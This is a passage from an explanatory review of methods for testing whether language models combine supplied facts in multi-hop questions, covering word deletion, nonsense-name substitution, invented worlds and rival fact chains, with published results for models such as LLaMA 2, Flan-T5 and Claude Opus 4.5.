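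Deleting a word can also change a model's output for reasons that have little to do with the word's meaning. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, removed single words from the reasoning of four Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3 models and checked whether the most likely next word changed. In one case, removing "and" changed it from "complete" to "significant". They then asked the models whether deleting words that had changed the next word would make a difference. The Qwen models wrongly said no for 31 to 80 percent of these words, depending on the model and dataset, and the Gemma models for 11 to 46 percent. People who reviewed 150 of the words that one Qwen model had dismissed agreed that 87 percent were superfluous to the reasoning. A different next word doesn't necessarily lead to a different final answer. But a drop in performance after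 a deletion isn't enough to show that a model was using the deleted word's meaning, and a tester can't find out by asking the model.

A better version of the 2024 test would delete only the bridge, keep the function words and mark the gap with a blank. Sugawara and colleagues similarly put a placeholder wherever they dropped a word. The tester would also run a control that blanks out an equally long phrase elsewhere in the same facts. As in the improved shuffling test, each prompt would need invented names and a second possible answer of the right type, so that without the bridge even a perfect reader would be right only half the time. A model must be using the bridge to choose between the answers if it scores near 100 percent on the complete facts, almost as high without the control phrase, and about 50 percent without the bridge.

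## Replacing names and other words with nonsense

Replacing a word with a made-up one, instead of deleting it, keeps the sentence whole, so a model can still follow the chain from the question to the answer. Suppose fact 2 of the Citibank question named the President in 1812 as Tarin Goss. A model that finds 1812 in fact 1 can use that year to get Goss from fact 2, but it can't have learned that answer in training because the name is made up.

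Researchers substitute nonsense words to keep a model from relying on memory or on the look of the answer, since "James Madison" is plainly a person's name. Substitution works fairly well against memory but less well against the second cue, because the surrounding words also show what kind of thing a name stands for. Whatever comes after "The President of the United States in 1812 was" must be a person, even if it's spelled "xqrv".

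### Anonymised news stories and masked documents

The method goes back at least to Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), who made about a million questions from CNN and Daily Mail stories for *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*. Each story came with bullet points that summarised it. The researchers removed one name from a bullet point, and a program had to read the story and fill the gap. But a program could fill some gaps without the story if it had learned which words often go together in the Daily Mail. For example, it could complete "helps you beat breast X" with "cancer".

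The researchers replaced every named person, place and organisation with a numbered marker, and reassigned the numbers each time a program processed the story. In one story, the broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson became ent212 and the BBC producer he had allegedly struck became ent193. The question asked which producer would not press charges against ent212. Someone who remembered the news could no longer answer without reading the story.

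A program can use a story without understanding much of it, so Hermann and colleagues went too far when they concluded that a program's score now truly measured reading comprehension. In the CNN stories, the entity mentioned most often was the right answer 30.5 percent of the time. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) built a simple classifier that got 67.9 percent of the CNN questions right, more than any of the 2015 programs. Its most useful clue was whether the words right next to the gap also appeared next to an entity in the story. Chen and colleagues judged that programs mostly matched the question to a single sentence.

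*Attention-over-Attention Neural Networks for Reading Comprehension* (2016) describes the anonymisation as less effective than expected. It would be fairer to say that it blocked one shortcut but left another open. Chen and colleagues also found that anonymisation sometimes left people unable to work out the answer.

Welbl and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, applied the idea to questions that need several documents. They built WikiHop and a smaller set about drug interactions, MedHop. In the masked version of each set, they replaced every answer option with one of 100 placeholders, as in "Mumbai is the most populous city in MASK7." An option kept its placeholder throughout one question's documents but usually had a different one in the next question. These are percentages of correct answers:

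| Program | WikiHop: real names | WikiHop: masked | MedHop: real names | MedHop: masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Most common answer to that type of question | 39 | 12 | 58 | 10 |
| BiDAF, a neural network that reads the documents | 43 | 55 | 48 | 34 |

Masking reduced the second program to chance, as intended. But BiDAF did better on masked WikiHop than on the original. Welbl and colleagues explain that BiDAF had to mark out the answer in the text, and a one-word placeholder is easier to mark out than a name of several words. In MedHop every drug already had a one-word code, so masking brought no such benefit. *Question Answering by Reasoning Across Documents with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2018) points out that a masked entity also has the same form wherever it occurs. Real names vary ("the United States", "America"), and a reader has to know that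 they mean the same thing.

A placeholder can also reveal the answer. When Welbl and colleagues supplied only the documents that link the question to the answer, BiDAF scored 86 percent on MedHop with real names and 99 percent with masked ones. Those documents tend to discuss only one candidate drug, so BiDAF could learn what placeholders look like and return the one it found. Any test that supplies two facts and replaces only the answer with a placeholder could reveal the answer in the same way.

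### Bamboogle Gibberish

Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced only the answer. They lowercased names and scrambled the letters of each word, so David Dinkins became "ddaiv nkisdni", and they turned dates and numbers into made-up words. This covered 96 percent of the Bamboogle answers. The other four answers were a yes-or-no answer and three ordinary nouns. In the sample prompt, the question, fact 1, the bridge entity (New York City) and the answers in the worked examples are unchanged.

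They ran this version, called Bamboogle Gibberish, with the facts intact and with the words of both facts shuffled. These are ROUGE-1 scores:

| Model | Real answers: intact | Real answers: shuffled | Nonsense answers: intact | Nonsense answers: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 74 | 63 | 49 | 10 |
| Flan-T5 | 96 | 77 | 97 | 59 |

LLaMA 2 lost 25 points with the facts intact, about twice the loss that chance could produce. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the model relies on named entities, meaning it looks for something recognisable as a name or a date. They may be right, but the loss has at least three other possible explanations.

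LLaMA 2 may have found the answer and then misspelled it. Models read and write text in tokens, and an unfamiliar string like "nkisdni" usually takes several, which the model must all copy correctly. One wrong letter makes the whole word wrong under ROUGE-1.

The model may also have unscrambled the name. Each word of "Ddaiv nkisdni" is an anagram, and the rest of the sentence identifies him. The worked examples all have ordinary answers, which would encourage a model to write "David Dinkins". If the scoring compared answers with the scrambled string, that answer would have scored zero, even though it would show that the model had found the right place in the facts.

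The last possibility is that some of the original 74 points came from memory. LLaMA 2 had scored 28 with fact 1 alone, probably by reading the bridge and remembering the rest. It can't remember a made-up answer, so it would lose any points it had gained this way. These explanations predict different mistakes: a slightly misspelled answer, the real name, or something else. The total scores don't separate these mistakes, so LLaMA 2's wrong answers would have to be sorted into those groups to show which explanation matters most.

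### Does Flan-T5's steady score show reasoning?

Flan-T5 did no worse after the replacement. Mehrafarin and colleagues suggest that it may therefore be capable of transitive reasoning, which it may have learned from training on QASC and similar questions. They leave the idea for future work, and their results give little reason to accept it.

With the original names, Flan-T5 scored 95 when given only fact 2. Fact 2 makes the answer just as easy to find when it ends in "ddaiv nkisdni". The string follows the same words as the original name did, and nothing else in the prompt could be a first African American mayor. It's also the only gibberish in the prompt, which might help a model find it, as the placeholders helped BiDAF.

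The bridge also kept its real name, so the made-up answer prevents the model from remembering the mayor, but not the city.

The missing control is to give Flan-T5 only fact 2, with a nonsense answer. If it still scored about 95, its 97 with both facts would be no evidence that it combines them. If the score fell sharply, that would show Flan-T5 needed fact 1 when the answer was unfamiliar, which would make the case for reasoning much stronger. The test needs only about 110 short prompts.

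The result does show that Flan-T5 doesn't need a familiar name to pick out an answer, so the shortcut of looking for a recognisable person or date can't fully explain its high scores.

### Shuffling facts that contain nonsense

Shuffling the words lowered LLaMA 2's score by 11 points when the answers were real and by 39 when they were nonsense. Flan-T5's score fell by 19 and 38 points. The extra losses of 28 and 19 points are too large to be explained by chance. By the rough formula used for single scores, the threshold for a difference between two such drops is about 16 points for LLaMA 2 and 13 for Flan-T5.

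The two losses look alike in points, but LLaMA 2 started from a much lower score. Without facts, a model should score close to zero on made-up answers, so the share of the benefit that survives shuffling is roughly the shuffled score divided by the intact one:

- LLaMA 2 13B: 10/49, or 20 percent, compared with 84 percent for real answers
- Flan-T5: 59/97, or 61 percent, compared with 74 percent for real answers

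LLaMA 2 could hardly use the shuffled facts at all once the answer was nonsense, whereas Flan-T5 still got a lot out of them.

Mehrafarin and colleagues infer that models cope with shuffled facts mainly by recognising names. The scores are consistent with this, but shuffling also makes a nonsense name harder to put back together than a real one. The fact about Dinkins might become "mayor nkisdni of York was first The City ddaiv American New African". Anyone can rejoin "David" and "Dinkins", because one is a common first name and the other looks like a surname. No reader can tell whether "nkisdni" or "ddaiv" comes first, or be sure that they belong to the same name. The nonsense words are also in lower case, so they lack the capital letters that would have marked them as parts of a name.

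ROUGE-1 understates this damage. It gives "nkisdni ddaiv" full marks and, in its usual form, gives either string alone about two-thirds. If every answer had two words and Flan-T5 always returned just one of them, it would score 67, so a score of 59 could include very few completely correct answers. Mehrafarin and colleagues thought ROUGE-1 too generous after reading the answers.

By their standard, a model that reasons should do much worse on shuffled facts, and Flan-T5 does, dropping 38 points. But a much simpler procedure would produce a similar pattern: return the phrase at the end of fact 2, or look for a name if the sentence is scrambled. This procedure doesn't need fact 1, and it works with both real and nonsense answers when fact 2 is intact. It does worse when the words are shuffled, and worse still when there is also no recognisable name to find. The four scores don't prove that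 Flan-T5 works this way, but this procedure is enough to explain them.

### A whole world of invented names

In *SYNTHWORLDS*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) replaced names much more thoroughly. They took a connected set of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model write them up as 6,290 encyclopedia-style pages. Each page has two versions with the same sentences, one with the real names and one with invented names. Geoffrey Hinton might become Caleb Ardent, for example, and Toronto might become Metrovale.

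People get invented names that sound like people's names, and rivers get invented names that sound like river names. Names that depend on one another change together, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. All dates move by 39 years, which keeps their order and the intervals between them. Gu and colleagues left out measurements such as heights and populations, because a made-up mountain 8,848 metres high would still be easy to recognise as Everest. They also told a model that each invented page described something real under another name, asked it to guess what, and removed every page that it guessed correctly.

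For each world, they then wrote 1,200 questions that required joining facts from two to four pages. One question is whom the birthplace of the actor Ryan Reynolds is named after. He was born in Vancouver, so the answer is George Vancouver. In the invented world, the matching question is about Derek Veylan, who was born in Metronis, so the answer is Altheon Metronis.

In one condition the models had no documents. In another they had ten, including all the ones they needed. Gu and colleagues tested six models in all and give overall scores on these questions for four. The scores are F1, which combines the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave:

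| Model | No documents: real names | No documents: invented names | Ten documents: real names | Ten documents: invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6 | 0.2 | 88.1 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4 | 0.6 | 75.4 | 80.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.6 | 1.8 | 73.6 | 82.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.1 | 1.6 | 66.4 | 76.7 |

The first two columns show that the models could remember part of the real world but almost nothing of the invented one, as intended. The last two show that the models didn't need that memory when they had the documents. All four did at least as well with invented names as with real ones, and for every model except GPT-5-mini the improvement was clearly larger than chance would explain.

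This is far better evidence than Flan-T5's score of 97, because Gu and colleagues replaced the bridges as well as the answers and ran the closed-book test on the invented version. Each page also holds about 25 facts on average, so a model could rarely find the answer just by looking for the only name of the right type.

Still, they didn't run a single-fact test. A model might answer the question about Derek Veylan by finding the one sentence in ten pages that says whom a city is named after. Removing the page about Veylan and asking again would show how often this works. Until someone does that, the high scores show that models can answer questions from unfamiliar documents without relying on memory, but only suggest that they combine facts to do so.

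Gu and colleagues think the models did better with invented names because nothing learned in training interfered with their use of the documents. The scoring may also have contributed. An invented place usually has only the name in the documents, but a real place can have several acceptable names, and a model loses marks if it gives a different one from the answer key. Masked WikiHop had a similar advantage.

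Invented names did lower scores when the models had to find the documents. With a single search of the collection, GPT-5-mini scored 50 on the real questions and 24 on the invented ones. The search program, which relied on a language model, put 56 percent of the needed pages in its top five results for the real questions and 45 percent for the invented ones. Letting the model alternate between searching and reasoning narrowed the gap in scores to 16 points. Unfamiliar names therefore made the facts harder to find but no harder to use, so a tester who wants to study how models combine facts should put the facts in the prompt.

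A second task shows that models readily draw on memory when they can. All six models had to get from one page to another by clicking links, in at most 30 steps. When they could see only the links, they reached the target 15 to 31 percentage points more often in the real world. When they could also read the pages, the gap was 9 to 22 points. In the real world, GPT-5-mini's written reasoning mentioned something it hadn't yet seen on any page in 48 percent of steps when it could see only the links, and in 35 percent when it could also read the pages. For example, on the way to a page about Brussels, one model reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium.

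The models are from 2025 or earlier and well behind the current ones, but the method is easy to repeat. Building both worlds cost about $372 in model fees, and a tester can generate a new pair whenever the old pair may be in a new model's training data.

### How much meaning survives

Both Bamboogle Gibberish and the invented world leave ordinary words unchanged. Recent models can often recover much of the meaning even when those words are replaced too.

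Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most or all of the nouns, verbs and other content words in a text with nonsense strings. They kept the word order, small words like "the" and "of", and endings such as "-ed". They then asked models to translate this "Jabberwockified" text, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, into normal English. On its own, "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could mean almost anything. Given the surrounding passage, which was just as garbled and came from an unpublished text, a model translated the sentence as "He dragged a spare chair." The original was "He dragged a second chair."

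The models recovered the gist of a passage more reliably than its details, but the answer to a two-fact question is usually a specific detail. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro reconstructed the legal principle almost perfectly from a garbled passage about conflicts between American federal and state law, but its example was about cigarettes, while the original was about labels on hearing aids.

A single real name can help a model a great deal. In one garbled post, someone asked whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 translated this as a question about whether the seasoning MSG is safe to eat in the United States. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", o3's translation was very close: it asked whether a Dutch smoked beef counts as raw meat. Bamboogle Gibberish left most of its real names in place, so a capable model would have many more clues than o3 had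 here. For example, "the first African American mayor of New York City" identifies David Dinkins whatever name is used for him.

Larger tests support these examples, though less dramatically. Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, garbled 150 passages of fiction, screenplays and podcast transcripts and had GPT-5.1 translate them. They used another OpenAI model to measure how similar each translation was in meaning to the original, with 1 for identical texts. The average score was 0.59, against 0.43 when each translation was compared with a random passage of the same genre. The translations therefore carried information about their own passages, but most were far from complete.

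The similarity score is also crude. Lupyan and Yang found that in the middle of the range, a translation with the right gist and few correct details could score the same as one with the wrong gist and some correct details. So we can't tell from an average of 0.59 how often the model got the gist.

Memory explains some of the best results. The only passage that the model recovered completely was from *Great Expectations*, which it had surely seen in training. To test how much this mattered, Lupyan and Yang compared nine texts that were in the training data with nine unpublished student essays on the same topics. The familiar texts averaged 0.69 and the essays 0.61. This difference could be due to chance, but nine pairs are too few to rule out a real effect. One essay scored 0.92, so models can sometimes do the task with texts they have never seen.

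They also replaced every content word with "BLANK", and the average score didn't change. GPT-5.1 could evidently reconstruct the general sense of a passage without knowing which of its words were the same. Combining facts is different because it requires a bridge, which is something that appears in both facts. If every name is "BLANK", a reader can't tell whether the city in fact 1 is the city in fact 2, so nobody could reliably follow the chain.

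These abilities probably had little effect on the 2024 scores. Lupyan and Yang report that only reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did the task well, and LLaMA 2 and Flan-T5 aren't reasoning models. Models trained to follow instructions but not to reason did it badly, and models without instruction training couldn't do it at all. A newer model given the 2024 test may work out what the nonsense stands for. Two short facts give it less context than a long passage does, and GPT-5.1 did better with more context. But a fact with one nonsense name is also much less garbled, which may make it easier to work out.

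People can also recover some meaning. Lupyan and Yang describe an earlier experiment in which English speakers went through a garbled children's story of about 600 words once. Afterwards, 38 percent correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of the word that replaced "cricket", compared with 0 percent without the story.

### Choosing what to replace

The first decision is which names to replace. The table shows three choices applied to the question about the first African American mayor of the most populous city in the United States.

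| Replaced | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | What a model could still remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | The most populous city in the United States is New York City. | The first African American mayor of New York City was Tarin Goss. | The bridge |
| The bridge | The most populous city in the United States is Velmora. | The first African American mayor of Velmora was David Dinkins. | The answer |
| Every name | The most populous city in Orlavia is Velmora. | The first female mayor of Velmora was Tarin Goss. | Nothing |

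Only the last version prevents the model from using memory in either step. The first two also contain statements that may contradict what the model learned in training, while the last does not. If the model answers "David Dinkins" to the first version, it may have combined the facts correctly and then corrected an apparent mistake. For the last version, the question has to change to match, and it must leave out "African American" because that would point back to the United States. The partial versions are useful for comparison. If a model does much better when only the answer is new, it is probably getting the bridge from memory.

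The tester also has to choose between random strings and plausible names. Scrambled letters like "ddaiv nkisdni" are hard for a model to copy, they stand out from the rest of the prompt, and the model may unscramble them. Markers like ent212 are easier to copy but stand out just as much. Plausible names avoid these problems but can still reveal too much. Gu and colleagues warn that changing Tokyo to "Torioka" would still suggest Japan.

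Plausible names keep the answer-type cue, since "Tarin Goss" looks like a person's name. Random strings don't really solve this, because the grammar of the sentence also indicates the type of answer. As with shuffling and deletion, the better solution is to include a second possible answer of the right type. If a tester uses strings or markers, they should replace every name in the prompt, including the wrong candidates, so that the answer isn't the only odd-looking word. The worked examples should use the same kind of names as the test question. Otherwise, it's unclear whether the model should copy a strange name or correct it.

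Replacements have to be consistent within a question. If New York City becomes Velmora, it has to be Velmora in the question, both facts and any answer options, and "New Yorkers" has to change too. The names should differ between questions so that a model can't learn anything about them, which is why Hermann and colleagues reassigned their markers.

A useful control is to give the bridge a different name in each fact. Suppose fact 1 is that Velmora is the largest city in Orlavia, but fact 2 is about the first female mayor of Caldrith. Both sentences are still grammatical, which they wouldn't be if the tester had deleted the bridge, but they no longer connect. If the prompt also names the first female mayor of a third city, there is no reason to choose either woman, so a model that had been using the bridge to choose correctly should now do no better than chance.

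The tester should then repeat the closed-book and single-fact tests with the new names. The closed-book score should be close to zero, as it was for Gu and colleagues, and a higher score means that something other than the facts is giving away answers. The tester should also include a copying check, which supplies only "The first female mayor of Velmora was Tarin Goss" and asks who the first female mayor of Velmora was. A model that gets this wrong has trouble with the name itself, and its mistakes on the two-fact question may have nothing to do with combining facts.

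One-word names make scoring simpler, especially if the tester also plans to shuffle the words, because a single word can't be split up. The tester can then fairly require an exact match. If a test replaces only some of the names, the tester should count separately how often the model gives the original answer, since answering "David Dinkins" is a different kind of mistake from misspelling "Goss".

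## Adding competing facts so that simple matching fails

In most of the tests described so far, only one phrase in the prompt could be the answer. A tester can change that by adding a rival chain. For the Citibank question, it could be these two facts:

- Wells Fargo was founded in 1852.
- The President of the United States in 1852 was Millard Fillmore.

The prompt now contains two presidents in identically worded sentences. Only the year that links the facts, 1812 or 1852, shows which president the question is about. A model could still recall Madison from training, so competing chains of facts work best when every name is invented.

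### Three chains in seven sentences

This example has three chains, and the question comes last:

1. Lena Orrick was born in 1971.
2. Paul Temsin was born in 1958.
3. Ruth Calder was born in 1990.
4. Omar Vance was born in the same year as Paul Temsin.
5. Nina Holt was born in the same year as Ruth Calder.
6. Ivo Marsh was born in the same year as Lena Orrick.
7. In what year was Omar Vance born?

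The bridge is Paul Temsin, and the answer is 1958. The table shows how well some simple procedures would do on many questions like this if the tester paired the people at random.

| Procedure | Answer here | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Return any year | 1971, 1958 or 1990 | 33.3% |
| Return the last year mentioned | 1990 | 33.3% |
| Match "Omar Vance" to sentence 4, then stop | no year there, so a guess | 33.3% |
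| Match "Omar Vance", then match "Paul Temsin" | 1958 | 100% |

A single match doesn't rule out any of the three possible years. Matching the name leads to a sentence without a year, and matching the words "born in" leads to three sentences that fit equally well.

A score between 33.3 and 100 percent suggests that a model follows the chain only some of the time. If it follows the chain on a share f of the questions and guesses evenly among n chains on the rest, then

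score = f + (1 − f)/n

so f = (score − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n). With three chains, a score of 50 percent corresponds to an f of only 25 percent.

If the tester removes only sentence 4 in the single-fact test, a model can still work out the answer by elimination, because nobody else is then listed with Paul Temsin's birth year. Removing sentences 4 to 6 together prevents this, and the score should then fall to about a third.

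More rival chains make guessing less successful, but they also lengthen the prompt, which can itself cause errors. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) partly separates the two effects. Extra documents between the two needed ones lowered accuracy on two-hop questions, and documents on a related topic lowered it more than irrelevant ones. A tester can make the same comparison by replacing the rival chains with an equal amount of unrelated text.

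### From guessing to following the chain

Guo and colleagues gave rival chains to four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All four were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The researchers wrote six templates about families, places, languages, species and time zones. In one, a species belongs to a genus, which belongs to a family. They used invented names for places and species but ordinary first names for people. Each prompt stopped just before the answer, and the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the first word or word piece of each possible answer.

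Llama 2 7B could complete a single chain. Adding one rival chain halved the probability it assigned to the right answer in every subject, as guessing between two answers would. With up to five chains in the prompt, the right answer remained about as probable as each of the wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and OLMo 7B gave similar results with one rival. With more rivals, Llama 3.1 and Qwen favoured the right answer more than Llama 2 did, and OLMo favoured it less.

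To find out how a model might learn to do better than guessing, Guo and colleagues studied the three-layer network described at the start. For about the first 400 training steps, the network was learning to guess among the end points of the five chains. Its accuracy jumped around step 800 and soon reached 100 percent.

While it was guessing, the network distinguished end points from bridges by scoring the symbols. Each symbol that came second in a fact raised its own score and lowered the scores of symbols that had come first in facts so far. In the chain A → B, B → C, the bridge B gained from the first fact and lost from the second. C never came first, so it kept its gain. The end points of the other four chains also kept theirs, so the network had five equally good candidates.

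After the jump, the network used the double match described earlier. Sanford and colleagues had proposed a different method, in which each C first collects the A of its own chain, so the question then needs only one match. That method needs fewer layers for long chains, but the network didn't learn it.

The jump was sudden because each part of the double match is almost useless without the others. Guo and colleagues showed this with a simplified model that has only three adjustable numbers. α sets how strongly each symbol copies the one before it, β sets the strength of the first match, and γ that of the second. If S(u) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + M), where M reflects the number of competing symbols, the three parts work with strengths

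w₁ = S(α), w₂ = S(β × w₁), w₃ = S(γ × w₁ × w₂)

With a few dozen competing symbols, w₁ and w₂ both start at about 0.05 or less, so changing γ has well under one percent of its eventual effect. As the first two parts improve, the third has more effect, and then all three improve quickly together. The simplified model can't guess among end points, and it made no visible progress for about 1,000 steps before improving abruptly. This supports the researchers' view that the network's slow early progress comes from guessing and the jump comes from the double match.

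They then used this account to predict that if Llama 2 7B learned to follow the bridge, the number of rivals would hardly matter. They trained it on 1,000 prompts that each contained one rival chain, and afterwards, as predicted, it gave the right answer a high probability even with four rivals. This result doesn't show that Llama 2 uses the same three steps as the small network, because any method that follows the bridge would also work with more rivals, and the researchers didn't trace the steps inside Llama 2.

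### Base models on the birth-year test

The seven sentences above follow a test by Allen-Zhu (2025) in part 4.2 of the series *Physics of Language Models*. He trained 64 models from scratch with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, most on a trillion tokens of web text. Some were transformers, and the others were linear models, which compress what they have read into a fixed-size memory instead of keeping every word available.

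He first gave the models a one-step version, with five people's birth years and a question about one of them. With no other text in the prompt, every type of model scored between 99.1 and 100 percent.

The two-step version gave three people's birth years, then randomly paired each person with a new one. Allen-Zhu used three pairs because guessing between two would score 50 percent. The prompt ended with an unfinished sentence about one of the new people, which the model had to complete with the right year. Nearly every type of model scored within 5 points of the 33.3 percent expected from guessing, even though he counted the best of two or three training runs for each type. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50 percent. He used 1,000 questions for each setting, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points, so their advantage is too large to be chance. By the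 formula above, though, they combined the two facts on only about a quarter of the questions.

Even that advantage mostly disappeared when he spread 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text among the sentences. With the same amount of added text, the transformers stayed at 99.5 percent or better on the one-step version, so they could still find a stated fact but had difficulty using one fact to choose another.

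The order of the sentences probably doesn't cause these failures. A model that reads in one direction has already seen Paul Temsin's birth year when it reads that Omar Vance shares it, so it could look the year up then. Guo and colleagues always used the opposite order, with A → B before B → C, and Llama 2 still guessed. Allen-Zhu also tried cities, colleges and full dates in place of birth years, other wordings, and models that combine the two designs, but none of these made two-step answers reliable.

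### Larger models without written reasoning

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, can follow much longer chains. In one test, its prompt contained a lookup table for each step, and it had to answer immediately, with no chain of thought. A typical two-step question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. One table lists the atomic numbers of elements, and the other lists the winner for each year. Rubidium's atomic number is 37, so the answer is the 1937 winner, Roger Martin du Gard. Every name in the second table is a prizewinner, so the model can't find the answer just by looking for a prizewinner.

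When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-step and three-step question and more than 75 percent of four-step questions. Although the facts were real, memory can't explain these scores. Without the tables, the older Claude Opus 4 correctly answered at most 31 percent of two-step questions, Opus 4.5 did worse, and no model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

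The task is also very simple, since each step only requires finding an exact string in a table, apart from adding 1900 in questions like this one. A perfect score therefore shows that the model can chain matches together, which is composing in the sense used here.

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on newer models. They took chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, gave everything in them invented names, and mixed each chain with 16 competing chains that used the same relations. If a question asked for the birth year of a film's director, the prompt contained 17 films, 17 directors and 17 birth years. They also removed chains where a model might find the answer without combining facts, such as those whose first and last items were directly linked.

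With reasoning switched off, recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models all scored 100 percent on two-step questions, where guessing among the 17 answers would score about 6 percent. They scored at least 94 percent on three steps, but their scores dropped quickly on longer chains. Kimi, the best of them on long chains, scored 81 percent on four steps, 58 on five and 29 on six. When they had to recall real facts, the same models scored only 37 to 64 percent on two steps, even though Detkov and colleagues used only chains whose individual facts the model knew.

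A second task suggests that this success depends on having a single path to follow. The prompt listed links among 50 to 60 points with random two-letter labels, and the model had to name a point exactly two links from a given start. The three models named a direct neighbour 99 to 100 percent of the time but a point two links away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. Each point has about three links on average, so a random guess would be right roughly 14 percent of the time, and the lowest scores are no better than that. In this task, the model has to choose among several paths and rule out direct neighbours, without words like "director" to guide each step. Detkov and colleagues didn't test which of these differences matters most.

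Models that can search and reason also do well on short chains in more realistic conditions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories correctly answered all the questions designed to need two linked look-ups when the evidence was clean, and 91.7 to 100 percent of them when it was buried. According to the paper, some questions may be answerable from fewer documents than intended, so these results are weaker evidence that models combine facts than results from tests with rival chains.

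### What might explain the difference

| Model | Competing facts | Result on two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 1 to 4 rival chains | close to guessing |
| Allen-Zhu's base models, 1.3 to 8 billion parameters | 2 rival chains | about 33%; 8-billion transformers about 50% |
| Llama 2 7B after practice on one rival | 1 to 4 rival chains | high probability for the right answer |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | full lookup tables, repeated | 100% |
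| DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron | 16 rival chains | 100% |

None of these models could work through the steps in writing before answering, so written reasoning can't explain the differences in this table. Repetition probably isn't the main explanation either. It may have helped Opus 4.5, but Detkov and colleagues don't mention repeating anything, and their models still scored 100 percent.

That leaves size and training, which are hard to separate because the larger models have also had much more training of every kind. Size seems to help. Of the three sizes of transformer that Allen-Zhu trained on the same text, only the largest beat guessing. But a large model isn't necessary, since Llama 2 7B learned from only 1,000 examples to choose the right chain. The simplest reading is that small base models fail mostly because training on ordinary web text does little to teach them the double match.

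Allen-Zhu draws a similar conclusion and recommends including simple two-step examples early in training. He also argues that such skills are hard to add later, citing his earlier experiments on error correction and on using stored knowledge. Llama 2's quick improvement seems to be evidence against this, at least for a skill this narrow. But Guo and colleagues report results only for the kind of prompt they had trained it on, so it is unclear whether Llama 2 would also do better on the birth-year questions, which would be the more important result.

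Several explanations remain untested on the birth-year questions. Allen-Zhu gave his models no worked examples, and he doesn't report repeating the prompt or letting the models write out the bridge. He also didn't test versions trained to follow instructions. The first three would be easy to try because he has released the 16 transformers from the study.

Writing out the bridge would probably help, but the evidence is mixed. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts about people's spouses and birthplaces. The models answered two-step questions well if they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance if they had to answer at once. However, those models had to recall the facts from training, and facts supplied in the prompt are easier to combine. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding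 Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), the facts were in the prompt, and an instruction to think step by step lowered the average F1 score of six models by 0.02 on two-step questions and 0.04 on three-step ones. A model that already finds the bridge without writing it down may gain little from doing so.

### Changing a supplied fact

Rival chains show whether a model picks the right answer from several candidates. A companion test changes one fact and checks whether the answer changes with it. These are some possible changes to the seven-sentence example:

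| Change | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 1958 |
| Paul Temsin was born in 1983. | 1983 |
| Omar Vance was born in the same year as Ruth Calder. | 1990 |
| Lena Orrick was born in 1983. | 1958 |

The third row is the most useful because it changes only the bridge and leaves all three years in place. A model that ignores the bridge will tend to give the same answer as before. The last row is a control, since changing a rival chain shouldn't affect the answer.

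It's best to give credit only when the model correctly answers both the original and the version with the new bridge. Random guessing would then succeed one time in nine instead of one in three, and a model that always gives the last year would never succeed.

Altering a real fact can make the model's answer hard to interpret. Suppose the prompt with the two banks gave 1852 instead of 1812 as the year Citibank was founded. Combining the supplied facts would then lead to Fillmore, but a model that learned the true date in training may still answer Madison, either because it ignored fact 1 or because it corrected an apparent mistake. Invented names avoid this ambiguity, but real names are useful for testing whether the model will follow the prompt when it contradicts what the model learned.

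*CRiT-QA* combines altered real facts with rival chains. The researchers started from MuSiQue questions and kept the wording of each question. They replaced the bridge and the answer with fictional ones, and had a language model rewrite the supporting paragraphs to match. They then added one rival chain for each step of the question, each branching off at a different step. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers:

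| Supplied text | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original facts | 59.1 | 35.0 |
| Altered facts | 50.9 | 24.8 |
| Altered facts and rival chains | 47.7 | 19.3 |
| No text | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row confirms that the models couldn't remember the fictional answers. Altering the facts lowered the scores by 8 and 10 points, and the rivals lowered them by another 3 and 5. (The paper's main results give Gemini 44.3 on the full version instead of 47.7, without explaining the difference, so its 3-point drop is uncertain.)

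The researchers attribute the first drop to the difficulty of overriding remembered facts. That is plausible, but they don't report how often the models gave the original answer, which would show whether the models were relying on memory. The rewritten paragraphs may also contain mistakes, and unfamiliar names may be harder to reproduce exactly. Unfamiliar names alone probably aren't the cause, because models did at least as well with invented names in the experiment by Gu and colleagues. They replaced the names in the questions too, so nothing in the text contradicted what the models knew.

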